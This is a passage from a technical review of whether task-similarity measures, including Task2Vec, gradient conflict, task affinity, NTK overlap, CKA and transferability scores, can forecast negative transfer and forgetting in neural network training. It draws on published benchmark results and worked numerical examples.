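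Changing the language model caused a much bigger problem. *What to Pre-Train on?* (Poth, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2021) measured transfers from 42 sources to 11 targets with both BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with different pretraining. With RoBERTa, 203 of the 462 transfers (44%) were negative. The paper scored each method by its regret, which is how far the target's performance with the recommended source falls short of its performance with the best source. With BERT, the Fisher embedding's first choice had an average regret of 3.5%, compared with 12.1% for a random source. With RoBERTa, its regret was 18.2%, worse than the 14.1% for a random source. Text similarity worked with both models, with a regret of 3.0% for BERT and 4.9% for RoBERTa.

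The transfer results themselves changed much less. For a given target, Spearman's rho between the BERT and RoBERTa results averaged 0.68. Poth and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's Fisher vectors are more spread out, which makes distances between them less informative.

In at least one case, the embedding seems to have ranked the most harmful source first. Its average regret in RoBERTa was 31.8% on the two word-labelling targets. Given the scores that Poth and colleagues list for every pair, the average could be that high only if the top-ranked source for a task of finding names in text was SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Training on SNLI before that task cut the score from 85.7 to 32.3, the largest loss from any of the 42 sources.

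Task type is a much simpler clue than Task2Vec distance, and it was informative about harm. For 8 of the 11 targets, sources of a different type, such as question answering for a word-labelling target, lowered performance on average. Poth and colleagues used task type to improve rankings and did not test whether it could detect negative transfer, but any more elaborate measure should have to beat it.

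The largest comparison, *Less is More* (Schulte, Hamborg and Akbik, 2024), gave mixed results. It tested 1,553 source datasets on eight targets with a multilingual version of BERT. For classification targets, the best of the Fisher embedding's five top choices fell 13.1% short of the best source, the worst result of the eight methods tested. Counting the words two datasets share gave a shortfall of 1.8%. For regression targets, where the model predicts a number, the Fisher embedding did better than counting shared words, with a shortfall of 3.0% compared with 11.2%. Methods that run each source model on the target data did better still. A later section compares 23 measures, many of this kind.

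### Forgetting and harmful transfer

Forgetting is closer to spillover than source selection is, because it damages something the model could already do, whereas source selection concerns a task the model has yet to learn. Nguyen, Achille and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, tested whether Task2Vec distance predicts how well a network performs after learning five tasks in a row. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of image, such as two handwritten digits from MNIST or two kinds of object from CIFAR-10. They used training methods designed to limit forgetting. For each of 120 task sequences, they calculated complexity, the sum of the tasks' distances from the trivial embedding, and heterogeneity, the sum of the distances between consecutive tasks.

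On CIFAR-10, complexity correlated strongly with the final error rate (0.86 and 0.69 for two training methods), but heterogeneity correlated only weakly (0.30 and 0.21). On the digits, heterogeneity had no significant correlation with error. Heterogeneity may partly reflect how hard the individual tasks are, so Nguyen and colleagues then varied only the order of one set of five tasks. The eleven correlations between heterogeneity and error ranged from −0.26 to 0.05. Only four were significant, and in all four, greater distance between neighbouring tasks went with slightly lower error.

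This is limited evidence against using distance to warn of forgetting. The final error rate combines forgetting with failure to learn the later tasks, and in one sequence examined closely, the second was the main problem. In another, learning the third task increased errors on the second task but reduced errors on the first, which a sum over neighbouring tasks cannot show. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) used its own scale of task distance and found that forgetting was most common at an intermediate distance, a pattern that later theoretical work helps explain.

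None of these studies reports an AUROC or any other score for how well Task2Vec distance separates positive from negative transfer. There also seems to be no published test of whether it predicts harmful transfer in current large language models, although one may exist. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) uses a newer Fisher-based measure for a different purpose, to recognise which task a batch of data belongs to. With 32 examples per task and T5-base, a small language model, it found high similarity among three datasets about whether one sentence follows from another. This shows that the measure can recognise related tasks, but not that it can predict how training on one affects another.

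Task2Vec is also likely to miss some kinds of harm. If two sets of film reviews are identical except that the labels "positive" and "negative" are swapped in one of them, both sets get the same vector once the probe has a new classifier for each, so the distance is zero. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, this is appropriate for networks with a separate final layer for each task, because only that layer has to change. But a language model normally uses the same output layer for every task, so learning one set of labels would make its answers wrong on the other. The two sets push the shared weights in opposite directions, but Task2Vec squares the slopes, which removes this difference.

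## Does conflict between gradients forecast harm?

Comparing gradients can reveal swapped labels, which Task2Vec misses. The gradients of the two sets of film reviews point in opposite directions, and a developer can see this before training. Such a comparison predicts the effect of the next small training step well, but it predicts the effect of a whole training run much less well. In the most direct test so far, more conflict between gradients did not mean lower test accuracy. Predictions improve when researchers correct a gradient score with measured transfer gains, but they have tested this only on new combinations of tasks they had already trained together.

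### From one step to a full training run

Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the losses on tasks A and B. One training step on A with learning rate η changes the weights by −η g_A. If the step is small, the change in B's loss is roughly the slope of that loss times the change in the weights:

change in L_B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction, and B's loss then falls. It is negative when they point in broadly opposite directions, and B's loss then rises. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients gives their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. Researchers call a negative cosine a gradient conflict.

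An example with two weights shows where the formula stops working. Task A's loss is half the squared distance from w to (2, 0), and task B's loss is half the squared distance from w to (0.5, 1). Training starts at w = (0, 0), where g_A is (−2, 0) and g_B is (−0.5, −1). Their dot product is 1 and their cosine is 0.45, so the tasks look compatible. The formula predicts that one step on A at a learning rate of 0.1 will lower B's loss by 0.10, and it falls by 0.08. But further training on A moves w towards (2, 0), far past the point where B benefits.

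| Steps on A | w | Cosine of the gradients | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.45 | 0.625 |
| 1 | (0.20, 0) | 0.29 | 0.545 |
| 3 | (0.54, 0) | −0.04 | 0.501 |
| 7 | (1.04, 0) | −0.48 | 0.648 |
| 20 | (1.76, 0) | −0.78 | 1.290 |
| A's minimum | (2, 0) | undefined | 1.625 |

The small error in the first step comes from curvature, which the formula ignores. The next term in the expansion is ½η² g_Aᵀ H g_A, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of B's loss, and it adds back exactly 0.02. The large error arises because the gradients change as w moves, and the cosine was measured only at the start. With small enough steps, adding up the dot products along the path would give the total change in B's loss almost exactly, but that requires doing the training run that the forecast was meant to replace.

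The formula also compares B's loss with its value before the step. This is the right baseline for fine-tuning, and some safety researchers use it when they compare the gradients of harmless and harmful training examples, as a later section describes. In multi-task learning, however, the baseline is a model trained on B alone. In the example, training on A and B together ends at (1.25, 0.5), where B's loss is 0.41. That is lower than the initial 0.625, but training on B alone would have brought the loss to zero, so the transfer gain is negative even though the gradients agreed at the start.

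Gradient conflict tracks harm in simple cases. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) trained resistor networks on one task and then on a second. Both tasks used the same inputs, but the second task's targets ranged from identical to the first's to opposite. As the targets moved apart, the gradients became more opposed and the networks forgot more of the first task. But the paper calls gradient overlap a "local diagnostic" and warns against treating it as a complete theory of forgetting.

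### Lookahead affinity

Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, used the effect of single steps to decide which tasks to train together. They trained all the tasks in one network and, every ten steps, calculated what a step on each task alone would do to the losses on the others. The lookahead affinity of task i to task j is

affinity(i → j) = 1 − (loss on j after a step on i) / (loss on j before it)

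In the two-weight example, the affinity of A to B at the start is 1 − 0.545/0.625, or 0.128, and the affinity of B to A is 0.047. Unlike a cosine, then, the measure can differ between directions. *Measuring and Harnessing Transference in Multi-Task Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the work, showed that the affinity is approximately the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients, divided by j's loss.

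The Task Affinity Grouping (TAG) method averages the affinities between tasks over the training run, then searches for the groups with the highest total affinity. For a group of three or more, it estimates the effect on each task by averaging its partners' affinities with it. On nine attributes from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, TAG found better groups than the method of Standley's team, which trains a network on every pair of tasks, and was 22 times faster. On five *Taskonomy* tasks, TAG's groups had a 10.0% lower total test loss than one network trained on all five, but only 1.5% lower than five separate networks. Grouping the *Taskonomy* tasks by the cosine of their gradients worked equally well.

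A good grouping doesn't require an accurate forecast for every pair. Fifty and colleagues also used the affinities to pick a single partner for each of the nine CelebA attributes. The chosen partner was better than a random one for seven attributes, no better for the eighth, and the worst available for the ninth. The paper reports a correlation of 0.93 between the improvement from the chosen partner and the improvement from the best possible one, but leaving out one attribute with an unusually large improvement lowers the correlation to 0.63. For the ninth attribute, all the candidates had similar affinities, so a developer might have noticed that the forecast was uncertain.

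Affinities also depend on when researchers measure them. In the first steps of training, all the CelebA tasks seemed to help one another about equally. Groups chosen using affinities from the first quarter of training beat random groups by 3.67%, compared with 5.13% for groups chosen using the whole run. The best groups also depend on the training settings. Fifty and colleagues trained all 511 possible groups under three settings, and the groups that did best at double the learning rate were 1.2% to 3.2% less accurate at the original rate than the best groups for that rate.

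Zero affinity is not a reliable cut-off for harm either. The 2020 version reports that a step on one task often raises the losses on the others. If this also happens among tasks that benefit from joint training, a negative affinity does not imply a negative transfer gain. The mathematical guarantee for TAG assumes convex (bowl-shaped) losses and gradients of equal length, and it shows only that the partner with the higher affinity lowers a task's loss more in the next combined step.

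### Removing the conflict

If gradient conflict causes negative transfer, removing it should help. PCGrad, a training method from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), checks the gradients of each pair of tasks at every step. If their cosine is negative, it subtracts from each gradient the part that opposes the other. For task A, the adjusted gradient is

g_A − ((g_A · g_B) / |g_B|²) g_B

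At w = (1, 0) in the two-weight example, g_A is (−1, 0), g_B is (0.5, −1), and their dot product is −0.5. PCGrad changes A's gradient to (−0.8, −0.4), which is perpendicular to g_B. A small step against the adjusted gradient still lowers A's loss and, to a first approximation, leaves B's loss unchanged. PCGrad does not alter gradients whose dot product is zero or positive.

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, which introduced PCGrad, proposes that conflict between gradients does damage when the loss is also sharply curved and one gradient is much larger than the other. A negative cosine shows only that the gradients conflict, so on this account it is not enough to forecast harm. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad needs to process the tasks in random order to work well, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient is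 not always right. The proof that PCGrad converges covers only two tasks with convex losses.

PCGrad has made little difference in practice. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka, 2026) compared it with ordinary joint training on four benchmarks. The total loss was nearly the same on three, and PCGrad raised it from 4.83 to 6.20 on the fourth. Two larger comparisons, by Kurin and colleagues (2022) and Xin and colleagues (2022), found that methods of this kind do not consistently beat adding up the losses. These results are only indirect evidence against using conflict to forecast harm, since conflict could still be a sign of incompatible tasks even if adjusting the gradients doesn't make the tasks compatible.

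### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel shows why two tasks' gradients agree or conflict. For two inputs x and x′, the kernel K(x, x′) is the dot product of the gradients of the model's outputs on those inputs. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the model's output on the other. For a model with one output and a squared-error loss,

g_A · g_B = sum of error(x) × K(x, x′) × error(x′), over every x in A and x′ in B

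where the error is the model's output minus the correct answer, and each loss is half the sum of the squared errors. The kernel determines how strongly the tasks affect each other, and the errors determine whether the effect helps or hurts. If a model that is undecided between "positive" and "negative" trains on the two sets of film reviews, the kernel is the same for both sets, but the errors have opposite signs, so the gradients conflict.

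The kernel could in principle forecast the result of a full training run. *NTKMTL* (2025) explains that the kernel stays nearly constant during training when a network is extremely wide. The network's outputs then depend almost linearly on its weights, so a researcher can calculate the result from the initial kernel.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2020) measures forgetting by the squared change in a model's outputs on an old task after it learns new ones. In the paper's formula, this change depends on the errors the model still makes on the new task and on the overlap between the directions in which the two tasks can move the weights. With no overlap, or no errors left to correct, the old outputs stay the same. Greater overlap raises the risk of forgetting, so high similarity, measured as overlap, is a warning.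 But because the change is squared, a large value may reflect an improvement on the old task.

In networks of practical size, the kernel changes because the network learns new features, especially early in training. A calculation from the starting weights is therefore only an approximation, though sometimes a good one. *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity* (2024) replaces each training run with a simple classifier that takes compressed gradients as input. Its estimates of task affinity were within 2.7% of the values from full training and took 3% of the computation.

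However, accurate estimates of affinity do not guarantee accurate forecasts of transfer gain. Ayman and colleagues compared this method's scores for pairs of tasks with measured gains and found correlations ranging from −0.27 to 0.28 across their four benchmarks. In *Exploring Task Affinities through NTK Alignment and Early Training Dynamics*, Morello, Grégoire and Verboven recommend computing gradient measures early in training and averaging them over several runs, but they demonstrate this only on synthetic data.

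### Conflict and test accuracy

*Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, 2024) reports the most direct test of whether gradient conflict predicts how well a model does on new data. Each network had a shared encoder and a separate output layer for each task. Small image networks learned to recognise clothing, digits and letters, ResNet-18 learned the CIFAR-100 and CelebA tasks, and a larger network labelled street scenes and estimated their depth. The language model RoBERTa learned eight tasks from the GLUE language benchmark. Mueller and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size for these settings, then trained each model with three random seeds.

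They first compared single-task and joint training at points where both had reached the same training loss. In one experiment, the target task was classifying pictures of clothing, and the second task used other clothing pictures with either correct or random labels. Correct labels improved test accuracy on the target task, and random labels reduced it. Both effects appeared early, while the training loss was still more than a thousand times its final value. The other settings showed the same pattern. Negative transfer therefore does not arise simply because conflict stops the model from fitting its training data.

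Mueller and colleagues then looked for another property of training that might explain the differences. They measured how sharp the loss was around the model's weights, how much gradients varied between examples, and how large the Fisher information was early in training. None of these separated helpful from harmful transfer. On CIFAR-100, for example, joint training significantly lowered accuracy on four tasks and raised it on three, but it made the loss sharper for all seven.

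The main test of gradient conflict used only CIFAR-100, divided into 20 tasks of five categories each. Three tasks served as targets (flowers, fish and one group of vehicles), and each was trained with random sets of 1, 4, 9 or 19 other tasks. Conflict was measured throughout training by the cosine between the target's gradient and the combined gradient of all the tasks, averaged over 200 batches, with a lower cosine counting as more conflict. Since each target stayed the same while its partners changed, higher test accuracy on a target also meant a higher transfer gain.

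| Target | Correlation of conflict with the three training properties | Correlation of conflict with test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.59 to 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Vehicles | 0.64 to 0.83 | 0.21 |
| Fish | 0.70 to 0.74 | 0.76 |

More conflict was associated with a sharper loss, more variable gradients and higher Fisher information, all of which researchers have linked to poor performance on new data. But it was not associated with lower accuracy. For flowers and vehicles, the correlation between conflict and accuracy was not significantly different from zero. For fish, it was strong and positive, so a developer who rejected the partners with the most conflict would have rejected the ones that gave the highest accuracy.

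Much of the measured variation in conflict may reflect the number of tasks, because the combined gradient includes the target's own gradient, which makes up a smaller share of the total as tasks are added. If all the gradients had equal length and were perpendicular, the cosine between the target's gradient and the combined gradient would be 0.71 with two tasks and 0.22 with twenty. The measured values covered roughly the same range, from about 0.2 to 0.8. More tasks also bring more training images, which could explain the result for fish. The study is strong evidence against using total conflict as a warning, but weaker evidence about whether gradients can distinguish a good partner from a bad one.

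According to Mueller and colleagues, a 2023 study by Royer and colleagues found that gradient conflict at the start of training was only partly correlated with transfer, and that conflict near the end was irrelevant.

Harm can also occur when gradients show little conflict on average. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) found negative transfer between predicting an alloy's electrical resistivity and its hardness, although the average cosine between the two tasks' gradients was −0.0002. The amount of data mattered more. As the resistivity dataset grew from 5,000 to 25,000 samples, the model went from explaining 87% of the variation in hardness to explaining 76%.

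Gradient conflicts may be especially uninformative for large language models. *PiKE* (2025) found that they rarely occur when such models train on several tasks at once, because the tasks' gradients are usually aligned or nearly perpendicular. A warning triggered by negative cosine similarity would therefore almost never occur in this setting. *PiKE* studied tasks trained together, so its results don't show how often a fine-tuning dataset conflicts with abilities the model already has.

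### Tasks that share inputs

The best result for gradient similarity comes from *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang and Cheng, 2026). Zhang and Cheng trained networks to predict properties of molecules, such as toxicity and side effects. The cosine between two tasks' gradients correlated at 0.71 with the benefit of training them together. Accepting only pairs with a cosine of at least 0.10 avoided 77% of the cases of negative transfer and kept 85% of the beneficial pairs, a balanced accuracy of 81%. However, the benefit is an average over both tasks, so a pair could count as beneficial even if one task got worse. There is also no sign that Zhang and Cheng fixed the cut-off before seeing the results.

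They argue that gradients show how tasks relate only if the tasks share training examples. They tested this on a dataset in which every molecule had a label for every task, gradually reducing the overlap and checking how well gradient similarity matched the correlation between the tasks' labels. The match was no better than noise below 30% overlap and consistently strong above 40%.

This might explain the result of Mueller and colleagues, whose CIFAR-100 tasks have no images in common, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Azorin and colleagues' vision tasks used the same images, and gradient similarity was still little better than guessing at detecting harm. On CelebA, where every photograph has a label for every attribute, Ayman and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between TAG's affinities and the measured gains for pairs of tasks. If the overlap requirement does hold more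 widely, spillover will be harder to predict, because a fine-tuning dataset and the behaviour it unexpectedly changes usually have no inputs in common, as in the insecure-code experiment.

### Correcting gradient scores with measured gains

Ayman and colleagues' own method, ETAP, uses gradients as a first estimate and then learns from measured gains how to correct it. It begins with one training run on all the tasks together. At each step, it calculates how much an update based on task i should change the loss on task j:

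score(i → j) = −(g_j · weight change due to i) / (loss on j)

This is the first-order version of lookahead affinity, except that the weight change includes momentum, the part of the previous update that many training methods carry forward. ETAP averages the scores over the whole training run. For a larger group, it also averages the scores of a task's partners.

The next stage uses a few task groups for which researchers have trained a joint model and measured the gains. ETAP fits a spline, a flexible curve, to convert scores into predicted gains. It then uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large coefficients, to predict the remaining error from the list of tasks in the group. The ridge regression resembles the surrogate models fitted to measured subsets of tasks, but it only has to learn the error left by the gradient-based prediction.

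The four benchmarks were nine CelebA attributes, seven series of measurements from electricity transformers (ETTm1), ten tasks of predicting which peptides bind to a molecule (Chemical), and passenger numbers on ten bus routes (Ridership). The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured gains for a straight-line conversion of the gradient score, for the spline, and for the full method with ten training groups. R² is the share of the variation in gains that the spline predictions explain. Predicting the average gain every time would give an R² of 0.

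| Benchmark | Test groups | Straight line | Spline | Full ETAP | R² of spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 130 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| ETTm1 | 40 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Chemical | 230 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.50 | −0.04 |
| Ridership | 200 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

Gradients contain some information about transfer, but how much varies by benchmark. On ETTm1, fitting a curve instead of a straight line nearly doubled the correlation, so the relation between score and gain must be far from linear. On Chemical, the spline predictions were slightly less accurate than always predicting the average. Adding information about which tasks were in each group improved the results on CelebA and Chemical, which suggests that some tasks are better partners or easier to help, regardless of their gradients.

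ETAP is less convincing at predicting whether a gain will be positive or negative. With 21 to 37 training groups, its F1 score was 0.70 on CelebA, 0.31 on ETTm1, 0.94 on Chemical and 0.85 on Ridership. It beat the additive surrogate model on all four, but the scores are hard to interpret without the base rates. On ETTm1, ETAP's predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the gains in the same test. But giving every case the same label would have matched its F1 score if only 18% of cases had that label. ETAP can therefore be fairly good at ranking groups and still be poor at predicting which ones will help and which will harm.

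The forecasts did lead to better groups on most benchmarks. When Ayman and colleagues used ETAP to divide the tasks into four groups, the total loss on ETTm1 fell from 4.20 with joint training to 3.89, close to the 3.82 of the best grouping. On Ridership, the loss fell from 18.95 to 17.59, while the best grouping they found reached 16.79. On Chemical, ETAP's four groups did no better than joint training.

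The test groups were new combinations drawn from the same seven to ten tasks as the training groups, with the same data and the same type of network. The gradient scores also came from a run that included every task in the test groups. This is the easiest kind of out-of-sample forecast, and it doesn't show whether a curve fitted to one collection of tasks would work for another. To forecast the effects of a new task, a developer would have to add it to the joint run and train again. The ridge correction wouldn't help until someone had also measured gains for groups containing that task.

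## How well do representation distances and transferability scores predict transfer?

Many similarity measures can be computed from the representations of already trained networks, without joint training. Some measure the distance between two datasets, some compare two networks, and some score how well a network's representations fit a target task's labels. These measures often rank options better than chance, but the best measure in one setting can be among the worst in another, and counting the classes in the target dataset sometimes works nearly as well. The large comparisons report rank correlations, which don't show how often a measure correctly separates negative transfer from positive.

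### Distances between datasets

To measure the distance between two datasets, researchers pass both through the same pretrained network and compare the two clouds of representations. The Fréchet distance treats each cloud as a multidimensional bell curve with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

distance = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term measures how far apart the datasets' centres are, and the second measures how much their spreads differ. With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If two datasets have means of 0 and 3 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the distance is 9 + 1 = 10.

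The earth mover's distance treats a dataset as piles of earth, one for each class. Each pile sits at its class's average representation, and its size is the class's share of the images. The distance is the least work needed to turn one dataset's piles into the other's, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves. If one dataset has two equally large classes at 0 and 4, and the other has two at 1 and 6, half the earth moves by 1 and half by 2, so the distance is 1.5.

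Both distances are symmetric and, like Task2Vec, neither can detect swapped labels.

Distances can work well when the task stays the same and only the data change. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026) trained models to predict movement on one dataset and tested them on another, across 552 pairs of datasets. The further apart the two datasets were, the worse the model did on the new one. After fine-tuning on the new dataset, models also generally forgot more of the original one when the distance was larger. This is encouraging for forecasting forgetting, but the error on a new dataset doesn't measure transfer gain, because it isn't compared with the error of a model that had no source training.

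### Similarity between networks

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the representations that two networks produce for the same inputs. Let X and Y hold these representations, with one row per input and each column shifted so that it averages zero. The linear version, as given in *System identification of neural systems* (2023), is

CKA(X, Y) = |YᵀX|² / (|XᵀX| × |YᵀY|)

where |M| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. CKA runs from 0 to 1. If each network has only one unit, it equals the square of the ordinary correlation between the two units, so it is 1 even when one unit rises whenever the other falls. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) works in two stages. It first calculates how different each pair of inputs looks to each network, then correlates the two sets of differences.

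To forecast transfer from representation distances, a researcher trains a network on each task and assumes that tasks with similar representations will help each other. In Azorin and colleagues' test on vision tasks, a measure of this kind was no better than guessing at detecting negative gains. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of representation similarity, to find matching layers in networks trained from different random starting points, not to forecast transfer.

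Researchers have also tested whether networks trained on the same task behave more alike when their representations are more similar, which should be easier to predict than transfer between tasks. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) compared 24 similarity measures on networks for images, language and graphs. In two of their six tests, they trained ten copies of each network with different random seeds and checked whether pairs with less similar representations also differed more in behaviour. For BERT on film reviews, CKA had a correlation of 0.48 with differences in the predicted probabilities but −0.06 with differences in accuracy. For RSA, the figures were 0.44 and −0.23. Across all six tests, CKA ranked first on language, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs.

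CKA can also miss changes that matter. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that it fails to detect changes outside the ten directions in which the representations vary most. An unwanted behaviour that depends on a direction with little variation could therefore appear without a visible change in CKA. Conversely, researchers have altered networks to produce CKA values chosen in advance while leaving the networks' behaviour almost unchanged, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023).

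Two theoretical papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether similar representations imply similar functions. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows that two-layer linear networks can compute different functions with similar representations, or similar functions with different ones. Only networks that are robust to noise in their weights have to use task-specific representations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. However, it defines representational similarity as similarity on the task of reconstructing the input, which is a much stricter condition than a high CKA, so the proof does not show that CKA can forecast transfer.

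### Scores for features and labels

Transferability scores take a network already trained on the source task and ask how well it suits the target before any fine-tuning. LEEP (log expected empirical prediction) uses the source network's own labels. For each target image x, let s(z|x) be the probability that the network gives to source label z. Averaging over the target data shows how often each target label y occurs with each source label, which gives P(y|z). Then

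LEEP = average of log(sum over z of P(y|z) × s(z|x)) over the target images, where y is the true label of x

Suppose we apply a network that distinguishes dogs from vehicles to equal numbers of cats and trucks. It assigns every cat a 0.9 probability of being a dog and every truck a 0.9 probability of being a vehicle. P(cat|dog) is then 0.9 and P(cat|vehicle) is 0.1, so each cat's probability of being a cat is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Each truck's probability of being a truck is also 0.82, so LEEP is log 0.82, or −0.20. If the network assigned every image a 0.5 probability of being a dog, LEEP would be log 0.5, or −0.69.

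Other scores use the representations directly. LogME estimates how probable the target labels are given the representations, averaging over possible linear models so that one overfitted model doesn't dominate. H-score is high when the classes are far apart and the features don't duplicate one another. GBC (Gaussian Bhattacharyya coefficient) fits a bell curve to each class and measures how much the curves overlap. N-LEEP replaces the source labels in LEEP with clusters found in the representations.

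These scores have two drawbacks for screening training data. Computing them requires a network that has already learned the source task, so a developer with a new dataset would have to train on it first. They also have no fixed value above which transfer helps, so a LEEP of −0.20 doesn't show whether fine-tuning the source network would beat training a new one from scratch.

### A comparison of 23 measures

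Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, addressed the second drawback by scoring predictions in two ways. Absolute performance is the accuracy of a pretrained network after fine-tuning on the target. Relative performance compares it with the same network trained from random initial weights:

relative performance = (accuracy with pretraining − accuracy without it) / accuracy with pretraining

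Accuracies of 80% and 60% give a relative performance of 0.25. Only relative performance can show negative transfer, because accuracy on an easy target can be high even if pretraining lowered it. To predict relative performance, the study computed each transferability score for both the pretrained network and a random one, then applied the same formula to the two scores.

They ran over 42,000 experiments with 23 measures, 16 image datasets and 11 network architectures. In the main setting, they transferred networks pretrained on one of four source datasets to 12 targets that differed in both subject matter (the domain) and task. In other settings, they changed one factor at a time. They changed only the domain by using DomainNet, which has the same 345 categories in six styles, such as photographs and sketches. They changed only the task by removing classes from a dataset step by step, and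 only the architecture by fine-tuning 11 ImageNet networks on each of the 12 targets.

They measured success by weighted Kendall's tau, which gives each pair of items the weight 1/r + 1/s, where r and s are the items' true ranks. Mistakes near the top of the list therefore lower the score more than mistakes near the bottom, where the harmful cases are. In the earlier ten-source example, where a measure failed to detect the only harmful source, weighting raises Kendall's tau from 0.78 to 0.91, making the failure even harder to notice.

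The tables give the weighted tau for some measures. The architecture figures are averages of the results Sorkhei and colleagues list for each target. "Fewer classes" simply predicts a better result for targets with fewer classes.

| Absolute performance | Domain and task change | Domain only | Task only | Architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | −0.20 | 0.16 | −0.92 | – |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.31 | 0.06 | −0.94 | – |
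| LEEP | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| LogME | −0.47 | 0.63 | −0.24 | 0.37 |
| H-score | −0.43 | 0.63 | −0.71 | 0.10 |
| GBC | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Fewer classes | 0.55 | – | 0.98 | – |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

| Relative performance | Domain and task change | Domain only | Task only | Architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.93 | – |
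| Earth mover's distance | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.92 | – |
| LEEP | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.93 | −0.26 |
| LogME | −0.13 | 0.44 | −0.32 | 0.11 |
| H-score | 0.34 | 0.31 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
| GBC | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Fewer classes | −0.63 | – | −0.85 | – |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.49 |

GBC is the best predictor of absolute performance when domain and task both change, but it is among the weakest transferability scores when only the domain changes. LogME and H-score show the opposite pattern. The number of classes probably explains much of this reversal, because LogME and H-score do badly when it varies, and it is the same for all the DomainNet targets, where only the domain changes.

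Distances between datasets predict absolute performance poorly but relative performance fairly well. In the task-only setting, accuracy rose with distance, presumably because removing classes made the target both easier and less like ImageNet. But easy targets also gain less from pretraining, so greater distance correctly predicted smaller gains.

A simple baseline, the number of classes in the target task, does nearly as well. In the main setting, having fewer classes correlates at −0.63 with relative performance, so predicting larger gains for targets with more classes would score 0.63, higher than LEEP or either distance. Someone would have had to choose that direction in advance, but it is a reasonable guess because harder tasks leave more room for pretraining to help.

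These experiments also don't test whether a measure can rank source datasets for a given target, as a screen for harmful data would need to. Apart from the architecture test, each one fixes a source and ranks targets by how well the source transfers to them. A measure could do well in such a ranking just by tracking how hard the targets are, without identifying which source would harm a particular target.

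### The nearest-neighbour score

Sorkhei and colleagues recommend the simplest measure in the comparison. They split the target's training images into an 80% part and a 20% part. For each image in the smaller part, they find the 200 images in the larger part with the most similar representations and predict its label from theirs. The score is the share of correct predictions. If images of the same class already have similar representations, fine-tuning should need to change those representations less.

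This score was the only measure that never had a negative correlation for any individual source or target, but its average lead over other measures was often small or absent. For absolute performance, it trailed GBC and LEEP in the main setting and beat the class count by only 0.05. For relative performance, it was far ahead in the main setting, with 0.90 compared with 0.74 for the next best measure, PACTran. But it tied with several others when only the task changed, and led the average of the dataset distances by only 0.59 to 0.55 when only the domain changed. When only the architecture changed, it led EMMS, a score that uses labels from a large general-purpose model, by 0.49 to 0.47. Its correlations for individual targets in that setting varied more, from 0.04 to 0.87, compared with 0.35 to 0.61 for EMMS.

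Some of the nearest-neighbour score's lead on relative performance may come from the formula. The score is an accuracy, so the formula treats it the same way as the outcome it predicts. LEEP is never positive, so the formula as written can give a negative value for a pretrained network that fits the target better than a random one. For example, if the pretrained network has a LEEP of −0.20 and the random one has −0.69, the result is −2.45.

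The nearest-neighbour score has a natural break-even point, the score of a randomly initialised network. Sorkhei and colleagues didn't report how often that point separated helpful from harmful pretraining. For spillover, the relevant baseline is instead the model before fine-tuning.

### Unstable results

Earlier work had already found that the best measure depends on how the measures are tested. *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues, 2022) compared five transferability scores in about 715,000 variations of an experiment, changing the set of source models, the target dataset or the way the scores were evaluated. The variations are far from independent, since they reuse different combinations of about 440 fine-tuned models.

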